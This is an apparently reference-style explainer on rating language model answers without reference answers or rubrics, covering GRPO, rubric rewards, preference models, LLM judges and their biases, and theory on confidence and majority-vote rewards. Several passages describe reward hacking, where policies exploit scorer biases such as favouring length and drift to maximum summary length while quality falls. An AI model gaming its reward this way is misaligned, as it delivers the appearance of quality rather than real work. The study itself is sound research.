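# Scoring open-ended language model outputs without reference answers or rubrics

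## How open-ended answers are scored, and what references and rubrics add

Reference-free and rubric-free scoring methods rate a language model's writing without an example answer to compare it with or a written list of marking criteria. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that generates text in reply to a prompt. Developers need to rate its answers to improve it, but for many prompts, such as requests for essays, advice or summaries, no program can check whether an answer is correct. These are called non-verifiable tasks.

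Reference answers and rubrics make such rating easier. A reference answer is an answer to the same prompt, written by a person or a stronger model, that the scorer may consult. A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted and specific to the prompt, that the scorer checks the answer against. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rubric to educational measurement, where it is used to make marking explicit and repeatable. References and rubrics both cost money and narrow what can count as a good answer, so researchers have looked for ways to do without them.

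### What a reward signal is for

A reward signal is a number or ranking that a scorer gives to a model's answers, and it is used mainly in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the training loop. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a set of prompts, and a scorer rates them. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights to make well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, so it can't account for qualities the scorer misses.

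A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, introduced. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt and the scorer gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each answer's advantage, which sets how hard training pushes its probability up or down, is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

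*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers, but a group of four shows the same effect. Suppose the answers score 8, 6, 6 and 4. Subtracting the mean of 6 and dividing by the standard deviation of about 1.41 gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, while the middle two push the model in neither direction.

The advantages do not depend on the absolute level of the scores. Scores of 3, 1, 1 and −1 would give the same advantages, so a scorer for GRPO only has to compare answers to the same prompt. The overall size of the gaps does not matter either. Scores of 6.1, 6.0, 6.0 and 5.9 also produce +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Lambert discusses this as a known bias in mathematics, where it gives extra weight to questions that the policy gets almost always right or almost always wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division by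 the standard deviation, but it learns less from a hard question that one answer in the group happens to solve. The bias is probably more troublesome for open-ended answers. Even a small difference from an exact checker is real, but a tenth of a point from a judge of essays may be noise, and GRPO can turn it into advantages as large as those from a wide gap.

Developers also use reward signals without any training. In best-of-N selection, they sample N answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. In evaluation, they compare the scores of two models to decide which is better. A scorer can be good enough for evaluation and still be unsafe to train on, because training gives the model many thousands of attempts at finding answers that the scorer overrates. The reward can then rise while the quality it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse, which is called reward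 hacking.

### Where exact checking stops

In mathematics and programming, the scorer can be a few lines of code. Lambert gives the example of a model asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model puts its final answer in a marked box, a program extracts it, and the reward is 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. To score a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the program runs it and compares the results with known outputs. Training a model on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It was used to train the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1.

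Rules often cannot verify answers even to exam questions. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a large set of real exam questions, only 60.3% of the mathematical problems had a single-term numerical answer that rules could verify. The share was 45.4% for questions drawn from many college subjects. The remaining questions also have right answers, but these are phrases or explanations, and a program that compares strings of characters cannot distinguish a paraphrase from a mistake.

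Advice is harder still to score. Suppose a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for back pain. The two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. Answer A reads: "Avoid it: those two drugs together raise your risk of a bleed. Ask your pharmacist about paracetamol instead." Answer B reads: "You can take ibuprofen with warfarin for a few days, because the dose is low. Take it with food, and see a doctor if you notice black stools or unusual bruising." B is longer and more practical, but it is wrong on the most important point. Neither answer has a boxed final answer for a program to extract. A program that searched for the word "avoid" would also pass an answer that began "There is no need to avoid it", and it could not determine whether A should have mentioned black stools.

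### Comparing the answers with a reference

Suppose a pharmacist has written a reference answer: "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin, because the combination can cause serious bleeding. Paracetamol is usually safer." The oldest automatic scorers measure how many words, or short runs of words, an answer shares with the reference. BLEU (2002) did this for machine translation and ROUGE (2004) for summaries. If we count only single words, answer A contains one of the reference's 17 words ("paracetamol") and answer B contains eight. Answer B scores much higher because it repeats the question's vocabulary, even though it reverses the pharmacist's advice and is dangerous.

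The example is contrived, but these metrics do have this weakness. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that they need a reference for every prompt and penalise good answers that don't resemble it, and that several studies have found they correlate poorly with human preferences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 OpenAI paper by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, called both ROUGE and training on human-written summaries "rough proxies" for summary quality.

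A language model prompted to score or compare answers is called a judge. A judge given the reference does much better than a word count. It only has to recognize that A agrees with the pharmacist's two sentences and B contradicts them, which takes no knowledge of pharmacology. A reference mainly supplies facts the scorer may lack, along with one example of a successful answer.

Su and colleagues offer some evidence that a reference makes judging easy. They gave two different models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o, the expert's reference along with a policy's answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The two models agreed almost perfectly, with Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1) above 0.86 in mathematics and above 0.88 on the college subjects. They argue that judging without a reference is as hard as finding the first mistake in a response. Agreement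 between two judges is weaker evidence than agreement with the truth, since both may make the same error. The questions also all had objective answers, which essay questions lack.

### Scoring the answers against a rubric

A rubric breaks the judgement into parts. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a weighted sum over criteria $c_1, \dots, c_K$:

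$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of a criterion and $s$ is the score that a judge gives the answer on it, often just 1 for met and 0 for unmet. A short rubric for the warfarin question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Points to a safer painkiller | 3 | 1 | 0 |
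| Lists warning signs of bleeding | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Says that the combination is safe (a pitfall) | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **8** | **0** |

Answer A gets 5 + 3 = 8 and answer B gets 2 − 2 = 0. Divided by the ten points available, their scores are 0.8 and 0. Real rubrics are longer. Wolfe describes a training method, Rubrics as Rewards, that uses 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. Its developers tried two forms. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a program adds up the results, as in the example above. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list with its weights and gives one overall score. The developers then don't have to tune the sum, but they can't see how the judge arrived at the score.

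A rubric specifies what counts and how much, and it can do this badly. For example, a generic rubric with one point each for clarity, instructions on taking the medicine and warning signs would give B three points and A one. Adding up points also lets several small merits offset a serious fault unless the weights prevent it, so some rubrics mark certain items as hard rules. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a museum curator's request for five obscure artifacts, in which "exactly five" is a hard rule and engaging language is only a principle.

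### Learning from comparisons

A preference reward model needs neither aid when it scores. It is a language model that developers have trained on comparisons between answers, so that it predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Given a prompt and an answer, it outputs a single number $r$. The usual link between numbers and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

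$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted chance that people prefer A is about 69%. Adding 100 to both scores would not change this prediction. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss $-\log P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of the labeller's choice. The loss here is 0.37 if the labeller chose A and 1.17 if the labeller chose B. In the second case, training would push the two scores closer together and eventually make B's score higher than A's.

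A labeller who knows little about blood thinners might well pick B, which is fuller and more reassuring. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a comparison only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. The reward model then learns to favour whatever distinguished the chosen answers, including their length.

Comparisons replaced references in summarisation because they produced better models. Summarisation models often learned by imitating summaries that people had written, and OpenAI trained baseline models this way on Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes a 2020 project in which about 80 contractors compared pairs of summaries, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trained a policy to maximise the reward model's score. A policy with 1.3 billion parameters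 trained this way beat one with 12 billion that had only imitated the references. Synced (2020) reported that the reward model also predicted human preferences better than ROUGE did.

In the same account, labellers preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written reference summaries about 70% of the time, or 65% after the researchers controlled for length. Once a model writes better than its references, rewarding it for resembling them makes its writing worse. But policies trained against the reward model drifted to the maximum length allowed because labellers liked longer summaries, and with enough optimisation the summaries got worse while the predicted reward stayed high.

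### Asking a judge for a score, a choice or a ranking

By 2023 general language models were good enough that developers could have one judge answers without special training. Under the prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chat models, the judge must be impartial, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and ignore the answers' length and order (Lambert reprints the prompt). Whether this counts as a rubric depends partly on the definition. Chen and colleagues treat such overall judging as a precursor to rubrics, since it doesn't separate the qualities or tie them to the question. Wolfe likewise counts a judge with a plain ten-point scale as a rubric-free baseline.

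Pointwise judging asks for a score on one answer at a time. A judge that knows about warfarin might give answer A an 8 and answer B a 2. A judge that does not might give A a 6 for brevity and B an 8. Any leading model today knows this particular interaction, so the aids add little here; they matter for questions at or past the edge of what the judge knows. Wolfe lists this as capability bias, the tendency of judges to do badly on prompts they could not answer themselves. Pointwise scores also bunch together. If a judge gives every answer in a group a 7, the standard deviation in GRPO is zero and there is nothing to learn from the prompt. (Su and colleagues, who normalise rewards in a similar way across a batch, set them all to zero in that case.)

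In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. This catches differences too small to change a score on a ten-point scale, and it suits the Bradley-Terry model. But the order of the answers can affect the result, so careful users run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. Pairwise judging also takes many more calls to the judge. Comparing every pair in a group of 64 answers takes 2,016 calls, compared with 64 for scoring them one by one.

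Listwise judging asks for a ranking of several answers at once. With only A and B the ranking is the same as the pairwise choice, so add answer C: "Please check with your pharmacist first." It is safe but says little, and a sensible ranking is A, C, B. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to such lists by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the answers and then the best of those left. With scores of 1.2 for A, 0.8 for C and 0.4 for B,

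$$P(A \succ C \succ B) = \frac{e^{1.2}}{e^{1.2}+e^{0.8}+e^{0.4}} \times \frac{e^{0.8}}{e^{0.8}+e^{0.4}} \approx 0.28$$

against one in six if the order were random. A ranking does not record that B could put someone in hospital while C is merely unhelpful. A reward built on rank alone treats the step from A to C as equal to the step from C to B.

In all three formats, judges tend to favour longer answers and answers they wrote themselves. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human data is noisy but has little bias, while data from AI judges has little noise but more bias. Averaging over more samples reduces the noise but not the bias, which a policy can learn to exploit during training.

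### What the aids cost

Writing reference answers and rubrics takes expensive expert time. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, uses a separate physician-written rubric for each conversation. Even having a human labeller choose between two answers costs a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, according to Lambert, whereas a judgement from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. Writing a good answer or rubric takes an expert more work than choosing between two answers.

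A reference is also narrow. It records one good answer, but a request for a poem or career advice may have thousands that share almost nothing with it. For the patient with back pain, a heat pack and a visit to a physiotherapist might be excellent advice that the pharmacist did not think of. A rubric is more flexible because many different answers can meet its criteria, but an answer gets no credit for strengths that the rubric's writer did not foresee.

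Criteria also become outdated, as when medical guidance changes or a company revises its rules on what its model should refuse. A rubric is easier to update than a preference reward model, because developers can edit a line of text in a minute, while outdated comparisons have to be collected again. A criterion can also stop being useful during training. Once every answer the policy writes meets it, it no longer separates good answers from better ones. Shan and Shao describe methods that rewrite the criteria as the policy improves, and warn that the criteria and the policy can then drift together in a feedback loop.

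### Needing nothing at scoring time and needing no human data

A scorer is "reference-free" if it doesn't need a reference answer when it scores, regardless of what data it was trained on. A preference reward model, for example, reads only the prompt and the answer, but it may have been trained on many thousands of human comparisons. By contrast, Su and colleagues trained a small verifier on 160,000 judgements from a larger model, with no human labels, but it needs a reference answer every time it scores.

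Some methods depend on a reference answer in ways that are easy to miss. A rubric, for example, may be derived from one. Of the two rubric-writing prompts that Lambert prints, one takes an ideal answer as input and the other uses only the question. *Rubrics as Rewards* produced its criteria the first way. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) replaces the judge with simple rules on content and style, but a language model first extracts those rules from a reference. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a developer's report on a large model, describes a reward model for non-verifiable tasks that compares each answer with a fixed reference. A method can also remove the verifier and still need a reference. *RLPR* (2025) discusses one that rewards the policy for the probability it gives to the reference answer.

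Newer methods try to avoid references, rubrics and new human comparisons. Backward inference scores an answer by guessing the prompt from it and comparing the guess with the real prompt. A confidence reward comes from the probabilities a model gives to its own words, and peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other, independently produced answers. All of these still depend on human data, because every language model learns from human text, and most judges have also been trained on human preferences. But they can avoid new human labelling for the task at hand. The table separates what goes into building each scorer from what it needs each time it runs.

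| Scorer | Needed to build it | Needed each time it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker for mathematics or code | A program with rules for checking | The known answer or a set of tests |
| Word overlap (BLEU, ROUGE) | A formula only | A reference answer |
| Judge with a reference | A general language model, usually trained on human preferences | A reference answer |
| Small verifier (Su and colleagues) | Judgements from a larger model that saw references | A reference answer |
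| Rules extracted from a reference (*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*) | A language model to extract the rules | The extracted rules, and so a reference for every prompt |
| Pairwise reward model (*Step 3.5 Flash*) | Preference pairs | A fixed reference to compare with |
| Judge with a rubric | A general language model | A rubric, which may come from a reference |
| Preference reward model | Comparisons by people, or by an AI judge in their place | The prompt and the answer |
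| Judge without aids | A general language model, usually trained on human preferences | The prompt, one or more answers and a general instruction |
| Backward inference | A language model that can guess prompts | The prompt and the answer |
| Confidence reward | The policy or another language model | The model's own probabilities; in some versions, a reference answer |
| Peer prediction | A language model that can predict answers | Other answers to the same prompt |

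## Formal arguments about scoring without a reference or a rubric

A judge without a reference or a rubric can use only the prompt, the answer and what it learned in training. We can deduce some consequences of this limit, but we need experiments to measure how much they matter.

### Facts the judge does not know

Suppose someone asks whether a village pharmacy opens on Sundays. One answer is "Yes, until noon" and the other is "No, only on weekdays". If neither the prompt nor the judge's weights contain the opening hours, the judge can only guess which answer is correct, no matter how long it reasons or how fine its scoring scale is.

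Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, connect this limit with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Processing a signal cannot add information about where it came from. For a fact $F$ and a score $S$ computed from the prompt $x$, the answer $y$ and the judge's weights $\varphi$,

$$I(F; S) \le I(F; x, y, \varphi)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the right-hand side is zero, the score gives no information about the fact. A reference that includes the opening hours supplies the missing information. Other answers to the same prompt may also supply some of it, and peer prediction relies on this possibility.

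Some made-up numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose 30% of comparisons turn on a fact the judge does not know, and it is right on 90% of the rest. Guessing gets half of the 30% right, so its accuracy is

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78$$

Now give the judge a reference that settles the fact correctly in 95% of those comparisons:

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.95 = 0.915$$

The judge can also do worse than guess. If the false answers are usually more fluent, and the judge picks them 60% of the time in cases where it would otherwise guess, its accuracy without the reference falls to 0.75.

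Kumar and colleagues give a less obvious case. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not establish the cost. A judge that saw only this cautious reply found no error in three runs. Once it had the passages, it pointed out that the first passage gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot.

They also measured the effect on a benchmark of factual claims, using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it doesn't flag. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them, where chance is 0.5. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but using it did not make up for a missing source. The inequality only sets a ceiling and doesn't predict such figures.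 Most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues derived from their theory beforehand failed.

Source documents and reference answers affect a judge differently. For news summaries, a judge given only a correct reference summary did no better than one given nothing (0.552 against 0.565), and adding a reference summary to the article removed most of the precision gained from the article. This is probably because a reference summary is narrow, so a judge may treat true statements it omits as mistakes. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

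A rubric mainly specifies which criteria to use and how to weight them. "Gives the correct opening hours" specifies what to check without giving the hours, while "States that the pharmacy closes on Sundays" contains the fact. In the example above, a rubric of the first kind could at best raise the judge's accuracy to 0.85, by making it perfect on the 70% of comparisons it understands. Kumar and colleagues found a similar split when they varied a judge's inputs separately. The source accounted for the whole gain in errors found, and a statement of the requirements reduced false alarms the most.

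### Knowledge that a request for a score misses

The inequality limits what any question could get from the judge, but asking for a score may get much less. Language models can give conflicting answers to two versions of a question, one that asks them to produce the answer and one that asks them to check it. *RankAlign* (2025) measures this generator-validator gap, also called the validation-generation gap, by correlating the log-odds that a model gives a range of possible answers under the two versions.

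*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that small models score answers better by guessing the prompt from the answer than by giving a rating. The paper's hypothesis is that a model may write well but judge badly, and that a different question could recover some of the information its ratings miss. The gains were largest in the smallest models, where the gap between writing and judging is expected to be widest. They were smaller on factual accuracy than on staying on topic, which makes sense because a model can guess that "Yes, until noon" answers a question about opening hours whether or not it is true.

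Suppose that a third of the 30% of comparisons where the judge was guessing depend on facts it has learned but fails to use. If a better question leads the judge to get 90% of those right, while it stays at chance on the other two thirds, its overall accuracy rises from 0.78 to 0.82.

For facts, however, models often learn to confirm an answer before they can produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found this in eight open models they trained on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. Frontier models could neither confirm nor produce facts that their training data had barely covered, and rewording the question will not help in those cases.

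One result from the same experiments favours asking the model to generate an answer rather than judge one. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to a fact and trained the models further, the models produced only the new answer but confirmed both the new and the old one. A judge in that state would approve outdated medical advice, although it would write the current advice if asked directly.

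The size of the gap also depends on the model. *UQ* (2025) reports that on hard questions, models' ability to check answers grows faster than their ability to produce them. But a model that answers better does not always check better, so a developer cannot safely choose a judge by how well it answers.

### The metric's own favourite

Knowing more does not free a judge from favouring answers like its own. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, start from the observation that a translation system and a reference-free metric have the same inputs. A translation system scores possible outputs $y$ for a source text $x$ and searches for the best. A metric $M$ also scores $y$ given $x$, so someone could search for the output it rates highest:

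$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y M(x, y)$$

A highest-scoring output $\hat{y}$ exists, though the search for it may be slow. The metric therefore defines a translation system whose output is $\hat{y}$. Another system can at best tie with it, and a better translation gets a lower score.

One of the metrics examined, Prism-src, scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model, so scores closer to zero are better. In one example, the source is a German sentence about a man who isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The German word for hangover, *Kater*, also means tomcat. The human translation scored −1.6, while "he has only one powerful cat", which was found by the search, scored −0.4.

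Deutsch and colleagues then treated the outputs that each metric scored highest as references, and measured how closely other systems' outputs resembled them. This similarity correlated with the metric's own scores at 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE (also a translation metric) and 0.88 for QuestEval (a summarisation metric). In practice, scoring with these metrics was much like comparing every system's outputs with the metric's own top-scoring outputs.

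Every scorer has some output that it scores highest. For a scorer that uses a reference, this is usually the reference itself. This becomes a problem when the systems being scored produce something better than that output, which can happen even when the reference was written by a person, as OpenAI's summarisation work showed. The argument against scoring without a reference is therefore strongest where people still write better than the metric's underlying model.

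The evidence also has limits. COMET-QE, a metric trained on human ratings of translations, had a weaker tendency to score machine output above human writing. An earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that Prism-src's bias toward similar outputs had distorted its ranking of systems. Deutsch and colleagues accept that finding but still argue that the bias exists. They also used reference-based metrics rather than human judgments to decide which outputs were better.

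*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) later supported the argument with a proof that a weaker judge can completely reverse the ranking of better models. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 10 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Marked against the judge's answers, A scores 90, because it agrees with the judge on those 80 and on the 10 questions they both get wrong. B shares only five of the judge's mistakes, so it scores 85. A perfect model would score 80, and a copy of the judge would score 100.

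The full reversal requires two possible answers and models that are right wherever the judge is right. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B, which was 79% accurate on a multiple-choice exam, to mark ten leading models. Its scores badly scrambled their order but did not reverse it. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* warns that a high score from a judge means little if developers have built that judge into their search system or trained the system to imitate it.

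### How many human labels a judge can save

Developers can correct a judge's bias by having people label some of the answers. They take the judge's average score over a large set of $N$ answers, then add the average difference between the human label $s$ and the judge's score $\tilde{s}$ over a small set of $n$:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

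This estimate is right on average even if the judge is badly biased. Dorner and colleagues show that, with the best weighting of human labels and judge verdicts, it is at most as precise as an estimate from $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many human labels alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They then prove that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many answers it scores.

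For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also 90% correct. If half of the judge's errors are wrong answers it passes and half are correct answers it rejects, $\rho^2$ is about 0.20, and 800 labels give the same precision as 1,000 without the judge. If the judge rejects every wrong answer and errs only by rejecting correct ones, $\rho^2$ is about 0.44, and about 560 labels are enough. In both cases, half of the answers the judge rejects are correct.

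The limit for this estimator still holds when the judge gives graded scores. On the multiple-choice exam and on MT-Bench, savings exceeded a factor of two only when strong judges scored much weaker models. But if the judge makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to ten. References can help achieve this because they make judging easier than answering, and each reference can be reused for every later model.

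The proof assumes that developers choose which answers to label at random and know nothing in advance about the judge's errors. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) avoids the first assumption in tests of whether an update has made a model worse. It labels only items on which the old and new versions disagree, since the others cannot affect the difference. A bad judge can waste labels but cannot invalidate the method's guarantee. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of true and false positives into the estimate.

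These corrections help with evaluation, where developers need an accurate average, but help much less with training, where the reward must rank individual answers correctly.

### Why rewarding probability removes variety

Training turns a scorer's favourite into a target. The simplest case is a confidence reward equal to the log-probability of an answer under a fixed model $\pi_s$. A policy $\pi$ earns on average

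$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \pi_s(y \mid x) \;\le\; \max_y \log \pi_s(y \mid x)$$

The left side is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed its largest item, and it equals the largest item only if all the weight is on that item. Ties aside, the best policy therefore always writes the single most probable answer. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, derive this for the choice of each next token (a word or part of a word) and call the result triviality bias.

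Suppose $\pi_s$ gives three openings for a story probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A policy that uses them in those proportions gets an average reward of −1.03, while one that always uses the first gets −0.69. So the reward favours dropping the other two, even if readers like all three equally.

Ordinary training on human text also uses log-probabilities but does not have this effect. In that training, the text is fixed and the model's probabilities change, so the model does best by matching the variety in the text. With a confidence reward, the probabilities are fixed and the policy chooses the text.

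Developers can weaken this effect by penalising the policy for moving away from $\pi_s$. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. The best policy is then proportional to $\pi_s^{\,1+1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, this squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives the three openings 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. The policy loses variety but still produces all three openings.

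### How an initial majority takes over

In many methods the reward comes from the policy itself and changes with it. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such reward, majority voting. The policy writes several responses to a question, and a program finds the most common final answer. Responses that end in that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

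Let $p_k$ be the probability that the policy gives to the majority answer in round $k$. Training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the current policy. The exact solution multiplies the probability of every response that ends in the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and rescales:

$$p^{*}_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\, e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k}$$

The exact solution multiplies the odds on the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. A real update moves only part of the way, so $p_{k+1}$ lies between $p_k$ and $p^{*}_{k+1}$. The majority answer stays the same in the next round, so its odds rise again, and its probability converges to 1. If every update reached the exact solution, the gap to 1 would eventually be multiplied by about $e^{-1/\beta}$ each round, and smaller steps make it shrink more slowly. In the limit, the policy produces only the majority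 answer, and its different ways of reaching that answer keep their original proportions.

The theorem's two stated assumptions are that the majority answer stays the same throughout and that every update makes progress. The formal statement by He and colleagues requires only that $p_k$ keep rising, which would allow it to stall below 1, but their proof uses the stronger condition that each update closes at least some fixed fraction of the gap to the exact solution. The result also depends on penalizing distance from the current policy, because a penalty for distance from the original model would let the odds grow by $e^{1/\beta}$ only once.

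For example, suppose a small model names the capital of Canada as Ottawa 60% of the time and Toronto 40%, and the capital of Australia as Sydney 60% of the time and Canberra 40%. With $\beta = 1$ and full updates, the odds of each majority answer grow by a factor of about 2.72 per round.

| Round | Probability of the majority answer | Correct on Canada | Correct on Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
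| 1 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 97% | 97% | 3% |

The reward rises in the same way on both questions, and average accuracy stays at 50%. If seven questions in ten were like the Canadian one, average accuracy would rise from 54% towards 70%. A developer could get the same 70% without training by sampling many answers from the original model and choosing the most common one.

He and colleagues tested the theorem on four mathematics problems with 1,024 responses per round. The majority answer never changed, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% within 50 updates. Training runs usually use far fewer responses, which makes the majority less stable. With eight responses, an answer that has a 40% chance against a single rival would win outright in about 17% of rounds. He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a log-probability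 reward. The model kept its initial preference in 22 cases, whether that preference was right or wrong.

The proof for other confidence rewards is only a sketch, and it does not cover all of them. Majority voting requires final answers that a program can count, which essays lack. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect a similar pressure in open-ended writing, but does not prove it.

The theorem also treats each question separately, although all questions share the same network. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows how this can break the assumption of a stable majority. With two possible answers and three samples per question, the average push on a question's log-odds is proportional to

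$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $p$ is now the probability of one particular answer. The push is +0.048 at $p = 0.6$, −0.048 at $p = 0.4$ and zero at 0.5. In Ding's model, some parameters affect one question and others move the answers to all questions in the same direction. With $N$ questions, each one gets only $1/N$ of the training, so it settles more slowly as $N$ grows. The shared parameters collect the push from every question and do not slow down.

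With enough questions, the shared push can override the majority answers to individual questions before the model has settled on them. In the example, a slight tendency to name a country's largest city could grow until the model answered Toronto instead of Ottawa, even though Ottawa began as the majority answer. Ding found this kind of collapse in simulations and in a small network, where removing the shared direction prevented it.

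## Tests of judging accuracy with and without references and rubrics

Researchers can measure what a reference or rubric adds by keeping the answers fixed and changing only whether the judge sees it. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The judge then compares the same pairs. Its accuracy is the share of pairs on which it picks the same answer as people did, which would be about 50% if it guessed.

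### References written by a stronger model

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models as judges on five sets of answer pairs that people had compared. The sets include conversations, summaries written to specific requests, and pairs in which the worse answer is designed to look appealing. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote the reference answers. Each judge compared every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time.

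The researchers varied the instructions as well as the reference. A basic prompt asks which answer is better. Their detailed prompt without a reference lists qualities to consider, such as accuracy and verbosity. The version with a reference also explains what the reference is for. The judge should check facts against it, especially numbers, and mark down content that goes beyond it. The average accuracies were:

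| | No reference | GPT-4o's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| Detailed prompt | 73.7% | 79.1% |

The detailed instructions alone added 1.4 points and the reference alone added 1.7, but together they added 6.8. So most of the benefit appears only when the judge has both. The prompts also differ in other wording, which may have affected these results.

The gain from references also depends on which reference-free prompt is used for comparison. Shi and colleagues tried a prompt that asks the judge to list each answer's drawbacks before comparing them, which reached 74.0% without a reference. Another prompt, which has the judge write its own criteria and reference first, reached 74.6%. GPT-4o's references have a 4.5-point advantage over that prompt. On MT-Bench, the set of conversations, the best prompt with a reference scored 76.7% and an older reference-free prompt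 scored 76.5%, so the advantage almost disappears.

References that the judges wrote themselves serve as a control. The judge answers the question first and then compares the two candidates with its own answer. This adds no new facts, but it may bring out knowledge that the judge would not use in a plain comparison. Self-written references gave an average accuracy of 73.3%, one point above the basic prompt. Replacing them with GPT-4o's answers in the same prompt raised accuracy only to 74.0%, a difference well within the margin of error of about 1.4 points. GPT-4o's answers must have contained facts that the weaker judges lacked, since the judges later made good use of them with the detailed prompt. With little guidance, the judges mostly failed to use those facts.

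Weak judges gained the most:

| Judge | Basic prompt | Detailed prompt, no reference | Detailed prompt with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.0% | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.1% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.5% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.4% | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% |

Llama-3-8B improved by 17.4 points in all, but 12.2 of them came from better instructions and only 5.2 from the reference. Llama-3.1-70B gained almost nothing from either, and Qwen2.5-14B did slightly worse with a reference than without one. (The individual scores of all 11 judges average 75.8% without a reference and 80.0% with one, a somewhat smaller gap than the headline figures give.)

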